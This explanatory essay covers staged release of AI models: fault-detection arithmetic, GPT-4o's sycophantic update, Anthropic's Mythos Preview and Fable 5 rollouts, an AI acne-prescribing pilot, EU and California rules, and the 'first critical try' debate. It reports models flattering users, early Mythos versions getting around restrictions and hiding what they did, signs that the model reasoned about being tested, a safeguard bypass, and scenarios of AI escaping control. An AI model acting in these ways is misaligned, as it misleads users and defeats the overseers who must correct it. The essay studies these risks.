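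An increase in a known fault takes longer to detect than a new fault. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 conversations with the old model and twice in 100,000 with the new one, and monitoring finds every case. If the new model handles 500,000 conversations a day, the developer would expect 5 cases a day at the old rate and 10 at the new one. A rule to pause the release at 10 cases in one day would give a false alarm about 3% of the time and catch the doubling only 54% of the time. A rule to pause at 30 cases in four days would give a false alarm about 2% of the time and catch the doubling about 96% of the time.

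Those four days would expose users to about 40 cases, compared with 4,000 if everyone had the new model. More generally:

cases before withdrawal = daily conversations × share of traffic × fault rate × days until withdrawal

Releasing a model to a small share of traffic helps only if it doesn't greatly increase the time needed to detect a problem. It also does little to catch harm that builds up over weeks, because a four-day trial ends before the harm appears.

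### An update that users liked

OpenAI had several of these steps in place in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good before it released the update. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its change of tone, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy and had no test for it among its release checks. Despite these concerns, the company released the update because users had responded well.

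The trial measured approval through ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Flattery tends to raise approval, so a larger trial would probably have produced the same wrong result with greater statistical confidence. OpenAI had also begun to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training. It believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Both training and testing therefore favoured answers that please people in the moment.

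The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI could withdraw the model quickly because it controlled the servers running the model, but it could not take back the advice people had already received.

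OpenAI then decided that problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality could block a release, even when the user trial looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give more weight to expert testers, and planned an early trial for users who wanted to give direct feedback.

The testers' unease was weaker evidence than it seems in hindsight. Testers may feel that many harmless updates are slightly off, and a company that blocked every such update would lose some good ones. The company might have been able to find out within a few days whether the concern was justified, by asking the testers what bothered them and then writing a test for it.

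### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic added a round of tests before letting its own staff use Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff could normally use a new model as soon as its test results during training looked satisfactory. This time Anthropic kept the model out of its coding tools for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen checks, including a replay of a week of real coding requests from staff. The team found no sign that the model consistently pursued goals of its own, and staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026.

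The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. Early versions sometimes got around restrictions to finish a task, and in rare cases tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions, and changed the model's training in response.

Anthropic gives several reasons why the 24-hour check missed this. Its automated tester did not imitate very long working sessions well, and rare behaviour takes many sessions to find. A small test group could not cover the variety of tasks that staff later brought, and the short deadline encouraged people to look for blatant failures.

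The model looked safer than its predecessor in tests of its inclinations alone. It was dangerous mainly because it was more capable, so a rare reckless action could do more damage. A stopping rule based only on the rate of bad actions would not have accounted for this, so a developer also needs to consider how much harm the worst actions could do.

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not release the model generally, although its safety policy did not require this. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company gave access to a group of large companies and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. The limited release was therefore useful regardless of what Anthropic learned about the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that partners had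 found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations.

In that announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also noted how quickly the company had moved. Anthropic may have finished important work that week, or the earlier statement may have been cautious. Either way, an outsider could not tell which result had changed the decision.

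Anthropic restricted this release by subject. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that look for risky requests. These pass most requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with some of these safeguards removed, only to the selected partners. It also began keeping records of all use of these models for 30 days, partly because some attacks can be seen only across many requests.

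Outside researchers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. They found none, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. The rule of three does not apply to those hours, since the next attacker may be more skilled or try something different.

*Grounded*, by aicentral, reports that a safeguard made Fable 5 give deliberately weaker answers to some requests about building advanced language models, without telling the user. Developers noticed within hours, and Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible. Hidden restrictions make a staged release less informative, because users can't tell a deliberate limit from a fault worth reporting.

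On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Amazon researchers had reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, reported that Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

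Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that much weaker models could find the same flaws and write the same code. If so, the bypass gave attackers very little help. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after being unavailable for almost three weeks.

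Developers and officials had no agreed standard for how serious a bypass must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would still take, and how easily someone could find the method. Amazon's bypass would presumably have scored low on the first measure. If developers and governments agree on such scores before a release, they will have a usable rule for when to withdraw the model.

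### Prescriptions without a doctor

Utah is testing a staged release that reduces supervision as it adds patients. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began using AI to prescribe acne treatments there without a doctor's visit. The system examines photographs of the patient's face and a medical history, then chooses from eight creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes three stages:

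1. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy.
2. For the next 400, the AI sends the prescription and a physician reviews it within a weekly batch.
3. After 500 patients, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. Becker's Hospital Review reported a weekly sample instead.

Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the pilot (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). The first 100 patients therefore add little to the number of cases, but they reduce the error caused by differences between test conditions and real use, because real patients take their own photographs and describe their own histories.

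If no serious mistakes are found, the rule of three would put the upper bound on their rate at 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. The later spot checks are much weaker. If the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and one in 1,000 contains a serious mistake, a 10% sample has only about a 10% chance of including a serious mistake in any given month.

In addition to the spot checks, patients check in weekly, and Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that Nolla must tell the state about any harmful event within 24 hours. Nolla must also report how often physicians agree with the AI.

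Supervision should loosen based on how often physicians agree with the AI. The number of patients treated is a poor criterion on its own, because a system can reach its hundredth patient with bad results. In Utah's earlier pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew in the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Those physicians worked with Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review.

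If Nolla's physicians disagreed with 9 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement would probably be between 4% and 16%. Some of those disagreements might only be preferences between two suitable creams, so someone would have to sort the disagreements by seriousness before deciding whether to continue.

John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, doubts that any AI can meet the standard required to practise medicine alone. Utah is testing this in a fairly low-risk area, acne treatment. The side effects are mostly dryness, redness or peeling, and the pilot excludes severe acne, pregnant patients and pills. If the system does badly, the state can end the pilot and most patients can stop using the cream. This approach would be much harder to defend for a drug that can cause permanent injury with one dose.

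### Legal duties before and after release

Developers of the most capable models now have some legal duties at these steps, but neither the European Union nor California requires a regulator's approval before release.

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce those rules from August 2026. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. For the most capable models, they agree to assess severe risks before release and to send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why they consider those risks acceptable.

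They also agree to keep monitoring the model and to report serious incidents. The first report is due within 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to someone's health.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a report on each model by the time they release it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their procedures for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their assessments of each new model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. After release, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident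 poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use to the state. This matters in cases like Mythos Preview, where the worst behaviour occurred before any general release. But the incident rules have a high threshold. Flattery like GPT-4o's would not count under SB 53, and would count under the EU code only if it led to serious harm. For most faults, the main protection is still the developer's own rules for stopping a release.

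### When release cannot be undone

All these releases depended on the developer being able to withdraw the system. A developer gives up that ability by publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone who has copied the weights can train the model further to remove its safeguards. They can also keep running it, so the number of days in the formula for cases before withdrawal has no limit.

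Developers can still release a model in stages to some extent. In 2019 OpenAI published GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes over nine months, and looked for misuse of the smaller versions before releasing the largest. A developer can also offer a model through its own servers before letting people download it. Both approaches provide evidence about ordinary use, but people using a model through a server cannot modify it as they could a downloaded copy.

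The developer therefore has to test the modified model as well. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the resulting model was less capable than o3, which OpenAI already offered through its servers. This is the right kind of test because it imitates what an attacker would do. However, attackers can later use better training methods that did not exist when the developer had to decide whether to release the model.

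Open weights let researchers study a model closely and keep users from depending on one company. Withholding a model achieves little if attackers can already download an equally capable one elsewhere. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the Mythos class within 6 to 12 months. A delay of that length can still be valuable if defenders use it to repair their software.

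### The first critical try

A more extreme problem arises if a system could cause irreversible harm the first time anyone used it fully. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky considers a system that could kill everyone if its goals differed from what its makers intended. Engineers usually learn from failures and try again, but nobody would survive this failure. The engineers would have to succeed on what Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try".

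Yudkowsky accepts that developers can learn from weaker systems, but argues that some of the most important problems will not appear in them. A system too weak to overpower its makers has a reason to cooperate whatever its goals are, so its good conduct is little evidence of what it would do with more power. If abilities grow quickly, several things that kept earlier systems safe could also fail at once. In testing terms, the difference between the weak system and the strong one is a condition error.

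Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agrees in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that developers must get the first critical try right, but argues that they can still learn from earlier experiments and failures. Researchers can create similar failures in weaker systems and test remedies there. He also expects AI to help with this research before it becomes capable of taking over. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) makes a related recommendation to deploy less powerful versions first, so that developers avoid having only one chance.

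Both sides therefore agree that if there is a level of ability at which a single failure cannot be undone, somebody will have to cross it for the first time. They disagree about how well evidence from below that level predicts what will happen above it.

Yudkowsky's conclusion holds only if the decisive fault is absent or unrecognisable in weaker systems, or if ability jumps too far or too fast for anyone to act on the warning signs. The replies hold only if weaker systems show versions of the same fault and the remedies remove it instead of teaching the model to hide it. Each new system must also be similar enough to the last for earlier findings to apply, and developers must be willing to stop when the evidence is unfavourable.

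Mythos Preview gives each side some support. Its early versions showed reckless behaviour that people could survive, study and reduce through training, as Christiano would expect. But the checks before internal use missed the worst of it. In about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, the model's internal workings also showed signs of unstated reasoning about whether it was being tested. Anthropic warned that its present methods could easily prove inadequate for much more advanced systems. None of this settles the dispute, because no one has evidence from systems above the critical level.

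Staged release also starts too late for the case that worries Yudkowsky, a system that could escape its makers' control. Such a system might escape during training or internal use, before release. A developer who takes this possibility seriously also needs rules for when to halt training and internal use. Anthropic's 24-hour check was a modest example of such a rule.

### Choosing what to do next

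More testing is worth the delay if a particular test could change the decision about release. For example, OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy once its experts felt uneasy, and a developer planning to publish weights can first try to remove the safeguards itself. Repeating the same tests is rarely worthwhile when the main doubt is about real users, long sessions or other conditions that the tests leave out.

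Limited release is a reasonable way to resolve those doubts if the developer can answer yes to all of these:

- Would the worst plausible failure at this step be tolerable, even if it happened on the first day?
- Will someone recognise a fault, using a measure that the fault itself doesn't improve?
- Can the developer withdraw the system before the harm becomes unacceptable?
- Do the users and tasks at this step resemble those at the next one closely enough to justify the next step?

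Nolla's acne pilot meets the first and third criteria fairly well. GPT-4o's user trial did not meet the second. Published weights never meet the third, so the developer has to be confident about the worst case before releasing them.

If a single failure could be catastrophic and irreversible, the developer should not release the system until it has strong evidence of safety gathered without releasing it. For example, the developer could demonstrate that the system lacks the dangerous ability, or that its safeguards have withstood serious attempts by independent testers to break them. The same standard should apply to internal use if the system could do that harm from inside the company. Pressure from competitors may make waiting expensive, and a rival's release may reduce the benefit of waiting, but neither is evidence about whether the developer's own system is safe.
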